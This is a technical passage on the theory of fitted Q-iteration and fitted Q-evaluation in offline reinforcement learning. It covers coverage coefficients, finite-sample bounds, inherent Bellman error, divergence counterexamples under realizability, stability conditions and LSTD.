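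The actual loss can be far smaller than the bound. In the two-state example, errors of up to 0.2 in every round give a bound of 40, twice the largest possible return, yet the greedy policy is optimal after enough rounds. Once moving has the higher fitted value in A, only the errors of the last two rounds can affect the difference between the values of moving and staying, because older errors change both values equally. The difference is 0.8 without errors, and those two rounds can reduce it by at most $3.8\times0.2=0.76$.

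### Average errors and the data that control them

The bounds so far use the maximum norm, but regression controls only the average error under the data distribution $\mu$. An error of 1 at a pair that makes up one in 10,000 transitions adds only 0.01 to the weighted norm. A policy that keeps returning to that pair would incur the full error each time. Greedy policies are prone to this because they choose actions with high fitted values and so favour overestimates.

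The remedy is to follow the errors along trajectories. For any distribution $\nu$ of state-action pairs, Chen and Jiang prove that

$$\|f_k-Q^*\|_{2,\nu}\le\|e_k\|_{2,\nu}+\gamma\,\|f_{k-1}-Q^*\|_{2,\nu'} .$$

$\nu'$ is the distribution of the next state-action pair when the current pair is drawn from $\nu$, the environment produces the next state, and the next action maximises the larger of $f_{k-1}$ and $Q^*$. The inequality holds because the two functions differ at that action by at least as much as their maxima do. Unrolling it gives the same geometric sum as before, except that the error from $t$ rounds ago is now measured under the distribution that a trajectory reaches after $t$ steps.

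It remains to compare those distributions with $\mu$. The concentrability coefficient $C$ is the smallest number such that

$$\nu(s,a)\le C\,\mu(s,a)$$

for every pair and for every distribution $\nu$ that some policy produces after some number of steps. Then $\mathbb{E}_\nu[e^2]\le C\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^2]$, so moving from the data to a trajectory multiplies an error by at most $\sqrt C$. If every round has a weighted error of at most $\varepsilon$, the loss of the greedy policy in the limit is at most $2\sqrt C\,\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

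Suppose the two-state problem always starts in A. For each of the three pairs, some policy reaches it with certainty, so $C$ is one divided by the smallest share of the data that any pair receives. With equal shares, $C$ is 3. If only 1 per cent of the transitions come from B, $C$ is 100, and the bound on the loss is about six times as large as with equal shares for the same regression error.

Evaluating a single policy requires data only about that policy. Jiang and Xie observe that $K$ rounds of FQE from $f_0=0$ estimate the return of the first $K$ steps, and that the error of this estimate is exactly

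$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{d_t^\pi}\big[e_{K-t}\big],$$

where $d_t^\pi$ is the distribution of pairs after $t$ steps of $\pi$. The errors keep their signs, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. The data must cover each $d_t^\pi$ separately. For methods that minimise the Bellman error directly, it is enough to cover the policy's occupancy, the discounted average of these distributions.

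Covering states and actions is a much weaker requirement than covering whole trajectories. Importance sampling, an evaluation method that needs no function class, weights each trajectory by how much more likely its actions are under the evaluated policy than under the policy that collected the data. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, where the data come from a policy that chooses uniformly at random. For a policy that always takes the same action, the state-action density ratio is 2, but the weight of a ten-step trajectory can be 1,024.

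Even the density ratio can overstate the difficulty, because it allows for every possible error function. Jiang and Xie replace it with the mean squared Bellman error under the policy's occupancy divided by the mean squared Bellman error under the data, and take the largest value over functions in $F$. In a complete linear class, these errors are linear in the features. Suppose the data contain only a state-action pair with feature 1 and the policy visits only a pair with feature 2. The density ratio is then infinite, but the Bellman error at the policy's pair is always twice the error at the pair in the data, so the refined coefficient is 4.

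Covering a policy's average feature vector is enough to estimate its overall return. If the policy visits state-action pairs with features 1 and −1 equally often, linear errors at these pairs cancel. The estimated return can then be accurate even when the individual values are wrong.

### Why control needs broader coverage

A greedy policy loses reward when the value estimates are too low along the optimal policy's path or too high along the greedy policy's own path. Data that cover the optimal policy control the underestimates. The overestimates are harder to control because the learned policy depends on the data, so the states it will visit aren't known in advance. The standard analysis of FQI therefore requires the data to cover every policy that the algorithm might produce.

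In some problems, no data distribution makes $C$ small. One example is a tree in which each of $H$ levels offers a choice among $|A|$ actions and every path ends at a different leaf. For each leaf, some policy reaches it with certainty, so $C\ge|A|^H$ for any data distribution. With two actions and 20 levels, this bound is over a million.

Chen and Jiang use such trees to show that the dependence on coverage cannot be removed by a better proof. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability one half, except for a single leaf that does so slightly more often. They give the learner a realizable class $F$ and a second class that contains the Bellman updates of the functions in $F$. The logarithm of each class's size is at most $2H\ln|A|$, but finding the better leaf still takes a number of samples proportional to $|A|^H$, even if the learner can explore freely.

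The coefficient $C$ can be small even when the state space is large. For example, suppose an agent in a maze with 100 cells sees only camera images, each cell produces its own images at random, and the latest image is enough to predict what follows. Chen and Jiang prove that some data distribution has a coefficient no larger than the number of cells times the number of actions. With four actions that is 400, however many images are possible. The same idea gives $C\le d|A|$ in a low-rank MDP of dimension $d$. In such an MDP, there are at most $d$ policies whose state distributions can be combined, with weights between −1 and 1, to give the state distribution of any other policy. An equal mixture of these distributions, with actions chosen uniformly, satisfies the bound. The result guarantees that a good data distribution exists, but a dataset collected for another purpose may be distributed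 very differently.

### A finite-sample theorem

These pieces combine into a full guarantee for FQI. Chen and Jiang assume that:

- the $n$ transitions are independent draws, with state-action pairs from $\mu$ and concentrability coefficient $C$;
- $F$ is finite and complete for $T^*$;
- rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, and functions in $F$ take values between 0 and $V_{\max}=r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

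Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of $\pi$ from the initial state distribution, and $\pi_k$ the greedy policy after $k$ rounds. Their proof shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_k)\le\frac{2V_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{56\,C\ln(|F|^2/\delta)}{3n}}+\frac{2\gamma^kV_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

For large $k$, a loss of at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$ therefore requires a number of transitions of order

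$$\frac{C\,\ln(|F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

The bound depends on the logarithm of the class size, as in ordinary regression. It contains $|F|^2$ rather than $|F|$ because the function that generates the targets depends on the same data as the fit, so the proof has to control every pair of a target-generating function and a fitted function. Covering every pair lets the learner reuse one dataset in every round without the bound getting worse as the number of rounds grows. For infinite classes, similar bounds replace $|F|$ with the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to a given accuracy.

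The required sample size grows linearly with the coverage coefficient, so a dataset with ten times the coefficient has to be ten times as large. It grows much faster with the horizon. The loss contains two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$, one from accumulating regression errors and one from acting greedily at every step, and the sample size scales with the square of their product, $1/(1-\gamma)^4$. Going from $\gamma=0.9$ to $\gamma=0.99$ therefore multiplies the sample size by 10,000, even though the target loss is a fixed fraction of $V_{\max}$ and so grows tenfold in absolute terms.

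The number of rounds affects only the last term of the bound. At $\gamma=0.9$, that term falls below 1 per cent of $V_{\max}$ after 73 rounds, the same number that exact value iteration needed in the two-state example. Further rounds lower the bound only slightly, because the regression error shrinks only if the dataset grows.

Under the theorem, halving the target loss takes four times as much data, as in ordinary statistical estimation. In the earlier analysis by Munos and Szepesvári, halving it took sixteen times as much. Chen and Jiang improve the rate by using the fact that random fluctuations in the comparison between a candidate and the correct target shrink as the candidate approaches the target. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* reports the same improvement for general nonlinear classes, from the fourth power of the inverse loss to the second.

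The constants are too large for the theorem to give a practical estimate of how much data is needed. With a million functions, $C=10$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.05$, it takes about 23 billion transitions to guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of $V_{\max}$. Riedmiller's neural network learned to balance a pole from roughly 1,200 transitions. The theorem is more useful for showing which quantities matter, and that the number of states does not appear in the bound.

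### When completeness holds only approximately

If $F$ does not contain $Tf_{k-1}$, the error in round $k$ has an additional part that more data cannot remove. Chen and Jiang bound it by the inherent Bellman error $\mathcal I(F)$, here in the weighted norm. As $n$ and $k$ grow, the bound on the loss levels off at

$$\frac{2\sqrt C\,\mathcal I(F)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

(They define the violation as a squared error, so it appears under a square root in their statement.) With finite data there is also a mixed term, the geometric mean of the sampling term and this floor, which never exceeds the larger of the two. The bound degrades gradually as the inherent Bellman error grows, but it can be loose even when that error is small. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and $C=10$, an inherent Bellman error of 0.01 allows a loss of 6.3 out of a possible 10.

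In the two-state example, a loss can persist even with unlimited data. If every function in $F$ gives both actions in state A the same value, and the data contain the two actions equally often, FQI converges to 17.27 for both. The exact update of that function is 16.55 for staying and 18 for moving, but the fit replaces these with their average in every round. The greedy choice is therefore again a tie, and breaking it in favour of staying loses 8 in value.

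Since $\mathcal I(F)$ is a worst case over the whole class, a sharper bound uses only the functions that the iteration visits. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir, 2026) measures how well $F$ fits the update of each iterate and discounts the errors of earlier rounds. Its bound can be informative even when $\mathcal I(F)$ is large, if the iterates stay in a part of the class whose updates $F$ fits well. A designer cannot know whether they will before running the algorithm, and so cannot use the bound to choose a class in advance.

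All these floors are proportional to the inherent Bellman error, and all of them rely on broad coverage. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that proportionality fails when the data cover only one good policy. They study linear classes with $d$ features in problems of $H$ steps and write $\varepsilon_{BE}$ for the inherent Bellman error in the maximum norm. Their algorithm is a pessimistic relative of policy iteration: it judges each policy by the lowest value that is consistent with the data. If $\varepsilon_{BE}$ is small enough, its expected loss relative to any comparison policy is at most the coverage coefficient of that policy times

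$$\mathrm{poly}(d,H)\Big(\sqrt{\varepsilon_{BE}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big),$$

up to logarithmic factors. When $\varepsilon_{BE}=0.0001$, the square root is 0.01, a hundred times larger.

No algorithm can improve on the square root in general. Golowich and Moitra prove this with only two steps, two features and four actions. From the data, the learner can tell how reward depends on one feature but learns nothing about the other. At the second step, it chooses between actions that have opposite values of the unknown feature and differ slightly in the known one. If it always takes the action that looks better, a difference of about $\varepsilon_{BE}$ determines which value of the unknown feature it gets, and the reward for that value may be very low. Choosing at random avoids this risk but gives up the gain from the known feature.

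The construction then adds a chain of states along which the known advantage rises in small steps from about $\varepsilon_{BE}$ to about $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{BE}}$. Neighbouring states are so similar that the learner cannot safely treat them very differently. If it randomises where the advantage is negligible, it must also randomise where the advantage is about $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{BE}}$, and it loses about that much.

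A learner that can gather its own data can achieve a loss proportional to $\varepsilon_{BE}$, so the square root arises from working with a fixed dataset. The comparison policy in the construction is not optimal, and Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the loss can be proportional to $\varepsilon_{BE}$ when a fixed dataset covers the optimal policy.

### Average reward, continuous actions and adaptive data

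The standard theorem covers discounted problems with finitely many actions and a fixed data distribution. Recent work relaxes each of these conditions while keeping completeness, but its guarantees usually require more data. The table gives the number of transitions that suffice for a loss of $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithms and all other factors. Here $d_A$ and $d_S$ are the dimensions of the action and state spaces. The last two rows assume that Bellman errors change at a limited rate.

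| Setting | Transitions |
|---|---|
| Discounted, finitely many actions | $1/\varepsilon^{2}$ |
| Average reward, independent transitions | $1/\varepsilon^{4}$ |
| Average reward, one long trajectory | $1/\varepsilon^{8}$ |
| Discounted, continuous actions, random transitions | $1/\varepsilon^{d_A+2}$ |
| Discounted, continuous actions, deterministic transitions | $1/\varepsilon^{d_S+d_A+2}$ |

In the average-reward problem the learner maximises reward per step over an unlimited future. There is no discount factor, so the Bellman operator need not shrink distances and old errors need not fade. Even exact value iteration can fail to find a good policy. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* restores a guarantee by pulling each new estimate back towards the starting function:

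$$f_k=\frac{k}{k+2}\,\hat f_k+\frac{2}{k+2}\,f_0 ,$$

where $\hat f_k$ is the regression fit. With $f_0=0$ this simply shrinks the estimate, less and less as the rounds go on. The loss after $K$ rounds is then at most the square root of a coverage coefficient times

$$\frac{8}{K+2}\,\|Q^*-f_0\|_{2,\mu}+\frac{2K}{3}\max_{k\le K}\|e_k\|_{2,\mu}.$$

Here $Q^*$ solves the average-reward version of the Bellman equation. Running more rounds amplifies the regression errors, unlike in the discounted case. Reaching a loss of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, each accurate to about $\varepsilon^2$. With independent transitions, the squared regression error falls as $1/n$, so this takes $1/\varepsilon^4$ transitions. With a single trajectory, whose transitions depend on one another, the bound on the squared error falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, which raises the number of transitions to $1/\varepsilon^8$.

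Both exponents rely on subtracting a constant from the estimate in every round to keep its values bounded. The subtraction does not change which action has the highest estimated value, but without it the exponents rise to 6 and 12. The error from violating completeness also grows with $K$. Choosing $K$ to balance this error against the term that shrinks with $K$ leaves a bound proportional to the square root of the inherent Bellman error, even with full coverage.

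Continuous actions break the coverage condition itself. If a robot explores by adding Gaussian noise to its actions, the probability that the data contain exactly the greedy action is zero, so the density ratio is infinite. Haußmann and colleagues solve this by averaging over a window of radius $\sigma$ around the greedy action. The data do cover the window, with a coefficient of order $\sigma^{-d_A}$. In exchange, the Bellman error at the greedy action may differ from its average over the window by an amount proportional to $\sigma$. With a regression error of order $n^{-1/2}$, the total is of order

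$$\sigma^{-d_A/2}\,n^{-1/2}+\sigma ,$$

and the best window gives $n^{-1/(d_A+2)}$. For a robot arm with six joints, halving the loss then takes 256 times as much data, compared with four times for a finite set of actions.

The calculation assumes that transitions are random enough to spread out over the states. Under deterministic dynamics, a policy can steer to a single state that the data never contain exactly, so the window has to include nearby states and $d_S$ enters the exponent. No learner can improve either exponent in general, according to lower bounds that Anthropic's Claude model proposed and proved and that Haußmann and colleagues verified. For deterministic dynamics, the lower bound applies to learners that draw states from a spread-out distribution, for example by restarting a simulator at random. The rate improves when Bellman errors are smoother. For some complete linear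 classes, the exponent does not depend on the dimension, because an error at one action always comes with errors at others.

The same analysis applies when the learner collects data as it goes, using a policy that depends on its earlier estimates. The transitions are then no longer independent, but given everything before the round, the function that generates the targets is fixed and the mean of each target is still the exact Bellman update. Each round is therefore an ordinary regression problem with zero-mean noise. This requires a fresh batch of transitions in every round and an exact maximum over actions. The argument does not cover replay buffers, which most deep reinforcement learning methods use to store and reuse old transitions, because the current estimate already depends on the transitions it would fit again.

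## Divergence when the function class is only realizable

Without completeness, fitted iteration can move away from a solution that $F$ represents exactly. This can happen even in policy evaluation, which involves no maximum over actions, and with unlimited data from every state.

### Two states and one parameter

*Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) gave what became the standard counterexample. State 1 always leads to state 2, which always leads back to itself. Each state has one action and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The function class is linear with a single feature, which equals 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Its functions therefore assign the two states values $\theta$ and $2\theta$, and $\theta=0$ represents the true values exactly.

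The next state is always state 2, whose estimated value is $2\theta$, so the Bellman update equals $2\gamma\theta$ in both states. Apart from zero, no function in the class has equal values in the two states, and the regression has to compromise. If a share $p$ of the data comes from state 1, FQE with unlimited data chooses the new parameter $\theta'$ to minimise

$$p\,(\theta'-2\gamma\theta)^2+(1-p)\,(2\theta'-2\gamma\theta)^2 .$$

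Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\theta'=\gamma\,\frac{4-2p}{4-3p}\,\theta .$$

With equal shares, each round multiplies $\theta$ by $6\gamma/5$. For $\gamma$ above 5/6, this factor exceeds 1, so FQE diverges from every starting point except zero. At $\gamma=0.9$ the factor is 1.08, so an initial $\theta$ of 1 grows to about 10 after 30 rounds and about 2,200 after 100.

FQE diverges for a wider range of $p$ as the discount factor grows. Below $\gamma=0.5$, it converges for every $p$. At $\gamma=0.9$ it diverges once more than a third of the data comes from state 1, and at $\gamma=0.99$ once more than about 4 per cent does.

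Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* that the size of the second feature also matters. If the feature in state 2 were 0.5 instead of 2, the factor would never exceed $\gamma$. Both classes contain the true value function, so realizability alone does not determine whether the iteration can diverge.

### Two steps that contract in different norms

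Each round of FQE applies a Bellman update and then projects the result onto $F$. The table shows one round starting from $\theta=1$, with $\gamma=0.9$ and equal shares of data. Since the true values are zero, the norms measure the value error.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Maximum norm | Weighted norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.58 |
| After the Bellman update | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.80 |
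| After the fit | 1.08 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 1.71 |

The Bellman update shrinks the maximum norm by the factor 0.9, as it must. But it also copies the large error in state 2 to state 1, which makes up half the data, and this raises the weighted norm. The projection then lowers the weighted norm. A projection can never raise this norm, because the target is the sum of the fitted function and a residual orthogonal to it, so by Pythagoras's theorem the fitted function can't be longer than the target. However, the fit raises the value in state 2 above both targets, which increases the maximum norm.

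The weighted norm and the maximum norm both grow by 8 per cent over the whole round. A contraction argument needs a single norm that one of the two steps, the Bellman operator or the fit, shrinks and the other does not expand. The two classical ways to get such a norm are to choose the data so that the Bellman operator contracts in the weighted norm, or to change the fit so that it never expands the maximum norm.

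### Data from the policy's own stationary distribution

A distribution $\mu$ is stationary for $\pi$ if drawing a state-action pair from $\mu$ and following $\pi$ for one step gives a pair that again has distribution $\mu$. Take two functions $f$ and $g$ and let $h=f-g$. The rewards cancel from the difference of the updates, so

$$\|T^\pi f-T^\pi g\|_{2,\mu}^2=\gamma^2\,\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\big(\mathbb E[h(s',a')\mid s,a]\big)^2\Big]\le\gamma^2\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[h(s',a')^2\big]=\gamma^2\,\|h\|_{2,\mu}^2 .$$

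The inequality holds because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The last step uses stationarity, which means that the next pair has the same distribution as the current one. Thus $T^\pi$ contracts by $\gamma$ in the weighted norm, and projection onto a linear class does not increase distances in that norm. The composition $\Pi_\mu T^\pi$ is therefore a contraction and has exactly one fixed point. If $F$ contains $Q^\pi$, then $\Pi_\mu T^\pi Q^\pi=\Pi_\mu Q^\pi=Q^\pi$, so FQE converges to the true value function.

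The result degrades gently when $Q^\pi$ lies outside the class. Let $\hat f$ be the fixed point. Pythagoras's theorem splits its squared error into $\|\hat f-\Pi_\mu Q^\pi\|_{2,\mu}^2$ and $\|\Pi_\mu Q^\pi-Q^\pi\|_{2,\mu}^2$, and the contraction bounds the first part by $\gamma^2\|\hat f-Q^\pi\|_{2,\mu}^2$. Rearranging gives

$$\|\hat f-Q^\pi\|_{2,\mu}\le\frac{\|\Pi_\mu Q^\pi-Q^\pi\|_{2,\mu}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} .$$

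The error is at most 2.3 times that of the best function in the class at $\gamma=0.9$, and 7.1 times at $\gamma=0.99$.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved that TD learning with linear functions converges when the learner samples states with their steady-state probabilities. They also noted that it can diverge when the sampling frequencies are unrelated to the dynamics. Their convergence proof required linearly independent features, a condition that Wu and colleagues have since removed.

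In the counterexample, the policy reaches state 2 within one step and stays there. The stationary distribution therefore has $p=0$, and the factor is $\gamma$.

The data need not match the stationary distribution exactly. Let $C_{\mathrm{ds}}$ be the smallest number for which

$$\mathbb E\big[f(s',a')^2\big]\le C_{\mathrm{ds}}\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[f(s,a)^2\big]$$

for every function $f$ in the linear class. Replacing the last equality in the contraction proof with this inequality gives a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{ds}}}$, so FQE converges whenever $C_{\mathrm{ds}}<1/\gamma^2$. Perdomo and colleagues call this condition low distribution shift. It is sufficient but not necessary. In the counterexample $C_{\mathrm{ds}}=4/(4-3p)$, so at $\gamma=0.9$ the condition guarantees convergence only up to $p\approx0.25$, while FQE actually converges up to $p=1/3$.

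The margin is narrow for long horizons, because $1/\gamma^2$ is 1.23 at $\gamma=0.9$ but only 1.02 at $\gamma=0.99$. Wu and colleagues note that even data collected by following $\pi$ may not be exactly stationary, because the observed frequencies of pairs fluctuate. An offline dataset usually comes from a different policy, and the fix then requires reweighting the data.

### Fits that only average their targets

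The other repair keeps the data and changes the fitting rule. The main examples in Gordon's convergence proof are averagers, which predict a weighted average of the targets. If $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the pairs in the data and $g$ gives their targets, the fitted function is

$$(Mg)(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,g(x_i),\qquad w_i(x)\ge0,\quad \sum_i w_i(x)\le1 ,$$

with weights that do not depend on the targets. For two sets of targets $g$ and $h$,

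$$|(Mg)(x)-(Mh)(x)|\le\sum_i w_i(x)\,|g(x_i)-h(x_i)|\le\|g-h\|_\infty .$$

$T$ contracts by $\gamma$ in the same norm, so $MT$ does too, and the iteration converges from any starting point and for any data distribution. The proof uses only the maximum-norm contraction, so it covers control as well as policy evaluation.

Nearest-neighbour averaging satisfies the definition, and so does a regression tree with fixed splits, which is why the fixed trees of Ernst and colleagues converged. If a tree chooses new splits in every round, its weights depend on the targets and the proof does not apply. Least squares in the counterexample is not an averager, because it predicted 2.16 from two targets of 1.8.

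With the same function class, fitted value iteration can converge under one fitting rule and diverge under another. In the counterexample, suppose the learner fits $\theta$ to the target in state 2 alone. The fitted value then equals that target in state 2 and half of it in state 1. The weights 1 and 1/2 are valid averager weights, so the iteration converges to zero for every $\gamma$ below 1.

Gordon observed that the approximate algorithm exactly solves an altered environment, which the weights also define. Its only state-action pairs are the data points. After each ordinary transition to a new pair $x$, the process jumps to data point $x_i$ with probability $w_i(x)$ and ends the episode with any remaining probability. For a fixed policy, the averager performs the same calculations as exact value iteration in this environment, so it converges, but to the values of the altered environment.

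The resulting bias can be large. Let $\hat f$ be the fixed point of $MT$. Comparing $\hat f=MT\hat f$ with $MQ=MTQ$ gives

$$\|\hat f-Q\|_\infty\le\frac{\|Q-MQ\|_\infty}{1-\gamma} .$$

Realizability does not make the numerator zero, because an averager can distort functions it can represent. Suppose two states each lead only to themselves, with rewards 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, so their true values are 0 and 10. Suppose also that the fit gives each state three quarters of its own target plus one quarter of the other's. Such fits can produce any pair of values, so the class is both realizable and complete. The iteration still converges to about 4.5 and 5.5, because each round averages the values again and the distortion accumulates.

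Recent work extends the idea to infinitely many features. Wang (2026), in *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation*, replaces the parameter vector with a continuous function $\theta$ on a compact "latent" space. A reconstruction map $\Phi$ turns $\theta$ into a value function, using non-negative features whose total weight at any state-action pair is at most 1. A compression map $K$ goes the other way: each coefficient is a weighted average of the value function over the data distribution. Neither map expands the maximum norm, so the iteration

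$$\theta\ \leftarrow\ K\,T^*\Phi\,\theta$$

is a contraction with factor $\gamma$. The error of its fixed point is at most $\|Q^*-\Phi KQ^*\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, the same bound as above with $M=\Phi K$.

The normalising constant for the weights in $K$ depends on the stationary distribution of the policy that collected the data, which the learner does not know. Wang gives two algorithms that learn from a single trajectory. One omits the constant, which preserves the fixed point but slows convergence for rarely visited parts of the latent space. The other estimates the constant during learning.

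For both, the error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, and the guarantee depends on the number of small balls needed to cover the latent space rather than on the number of coefficients. One application trains only the output layer of a neural network, with the other layers frozen, and treats each neuron in the last hidden layer as a point in the latent space. Neurons that respond almost identically to every state and action then count as roughly one neuron, so a very wide layer does not necessarily need much more data. The weights must still be non-negative and bounded, which excludes the unconstrained least-squares fit that ordinary linear methods use.

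### The exact condition for linear FQE

For linear classes, convergence under any data distribution depends on a single matrix. Let $\phi$ and $\phi'$ be the feature vectors of the current and next state-action pairs, with the next action drawn from $\pi$, and define

$$\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}=\mathbb E[\phi\phi^\top],\qquad \Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}=\mathbb E[\phi\phi'^\top],\qquad b=\mathbb E[\phi\,r] .$$

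Assume that $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is invertible, so that each regression has exactly one solution. With unlimited data, FQE computes

$$\theta_{k+1}=\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}^{-1}\big(b+\gamma\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}\theta_k\big) .$$

If $\theta^*$ represents $Q^\pi$, multiplying the Bellman equation by $\phi$ and averaging over the data shows that $\theta^*$ is a fixed point of this recursion. Subtracting it from both sides gives

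$$\theta_k-\theta^*=\big(\gamma\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}\big)^k(\theta_0-\theta^*) .$$

The right-hand side goes to zero from every starting point exactly when the spectral radius of $\gamma\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}$ (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues call this condition stability. In the counterexample, $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}} = 4-3p$ and $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}} = 4-2p$, and their ratio gives the factor derived earlier.

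Bellman completeness implies stability. Suppose $v$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$. In a complete class, the regression fits the Bellman backup exactly, so the discounted expected next value of the function $\phi^\top v$ is $\lambda\,\phi^\top v$. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so $|\lambda|\le\gamma$. Low distribution shift also implies stability, but neither condition is necessary. The counterexample with $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.3$ satisfies neither, and FQE still converges, with a convergence factor of 0.99.

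Stability is also sufficient with finite data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a large enough dataset, the error of FQE falls as $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ features and $n$ transitions, plus a term that vanishes exponentially with the number of rounds. The constant depends on how much the powers of the matrix grow before they shrink. They measure this growth with

$$P=\sum_{j\ge0}(W^j)^\top W^j,\qquad W=\gamma\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}^{-1/2}\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}^{-1/2} ,$$

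where $W$ has the same eigenvalues as the original matrix.

This can be much more informative than the usual factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose a state with feature 1 repeats with probability 0.7 and otherwise leads to a permanent state with feature 0 and reward 0. If the data come from the first state, then $P=1/(1-(0.7\gamma)^2)$. This stays below 2 however close $\gamma$ is to 1, because the rewards stop after a few steps even when the nominal horizon is long.

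When the spectral radius exceeds 1, the iteration drifts away from the right answer even if it starts there, because it amplifies sampling noise. Suppose that in the counterexample each reward is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so the true values remain zero. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose the data contain a million transitions, half from each state. Noise in the rewards typically shifts each fit by about 0.0006. Since FQE reuses the data, every round adds the same shift and multiplies the accumulated error by 1.08. After 100 rounds, the error in $\theta$ is about 27,000 times the original shift, or roughly 17, even though no state could be worth more than 10 with these rewards.

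This calculation treats the transitions as known, so reward noise alone causes the failure. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that if an eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value, the variance of this idealised FQE grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

### Solving for the fixed point directly

The fixed point still exists when FQE diverges, and for a linear class there is no need to iterate towards it. Least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD) estimates the averages from data and solves

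$$A\theta=b,\qquad A=\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}-\gamma\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}} .$$

If $Q^\pi$ is realizable and $A$ is invertible, LSTD's only solution with unlimited data is $\theta^*$. If FQE is stable, $A$ is invertible, because a singular $A$ would give $\gamma\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}$ an eigenvalue of 1. So LSTD succeeds on every realizable linear problem that FQE solves. It also succeeds on some that FQE doesn't. In the counterexample with equal shares, $A=2.5-3\gamma$, which is zero only at $\gamma=5/6$. At $\gamma=0.9$, the reward noise that led to an error of 17 for FQE in the previous calculation gives LSTD an error of about 0.008.

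Perdomo and colleagues also use this example, and state that $A$ is invertible for every $p$ and $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. This is slightly too strong, since $A$ is zero when $\gamma=(4-3p)/(4-2p)$. Their conclusion still holds, because LSTD works for all other pairs of $p$ and $\gamma$, including those where FQE diverges.

Near a singular point, LSTD is correct in principle but needs a lot of data. At $\gamma=0.834$, $A$ is about −0.002, and the same reward noise causes an error of about 0.8, a hundred times larger than at $\gamma=0.9$. Consistent with this, Perdomo and colleagues prove an error bound for LSTD that grows as $I-W$ approaches a singular matrix. How close $I-W$ is to singular also controls how much LSTD amplifies the approximation error when $Q^\pi$ is only close to the function class.

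At $\gamma=5/6$, every $\theta$ solves the equation. Each FQE iteration multiplies $\theta$ by 1, so with unlimited data FQE converges immediately to its starting value, which can be arbitrarily wrong even though the class is realizable.

More data cannot remove this ambiguity for methods of this kind. Compare the problem with zero rewards to one with rewards of −2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. At $\gamma=5/6$ the second problem has values 3 and 6, which the class represents with $\theta=3$. Yet with equal shares the average of feature times reward is

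$$b=\tfrac12\,(1\times-2)+\tfrac12\,(2\times1)=0 ,$$

the same as with zero rewards. The matrices $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}$ and $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}$ are also unchanged, so FQE and LSTD cannot tell the two problems apart.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that such a pair exists whenever $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is invertible and $A$ is singular. Any method that uses the data only through these averages must then fail on at least one of the two problems. Other methods can succeed, and in this example a table of the reward in each state is enough to tell the two problems apart.

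LSTD therefore dominates FQE for linear policy evaluation under realizability. FQE remains popular partly because it works with any regression method, whereas LSTD requires the fixed-point equation to be linear in the parameters.

### One linear system, several iterations

TD learning and partial fits also try to solve $A\theta=b$. Wu and colleagues write the expected update of each method as

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+M\,(b-A\theta_k) ,$$

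where the matrix $M$ is a preconditioner. An invertible $M$ changes the path of the iteration but not its fixed points. In this notation, $\alpha$ is the step size and $t$ the number of gradient steps before the target changes. The conditions in the table assume that $A$ and $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}$ are invertible.

| Method | Preconditioner $M$ | Converges from every start when |
|---|---|---|
| TD | $\alpha I$ | all eigenvalues of $A$ have positive real parts and $\alpha$ is small enough |
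| Partial fit | $\alpha\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}(I-\alpha\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}})^i$ | the spectral radius of $I-MA$ is below 1 |
| FQE | $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}^{-1}$ | the spectral radius of $\gamma\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}$ is below 1 |

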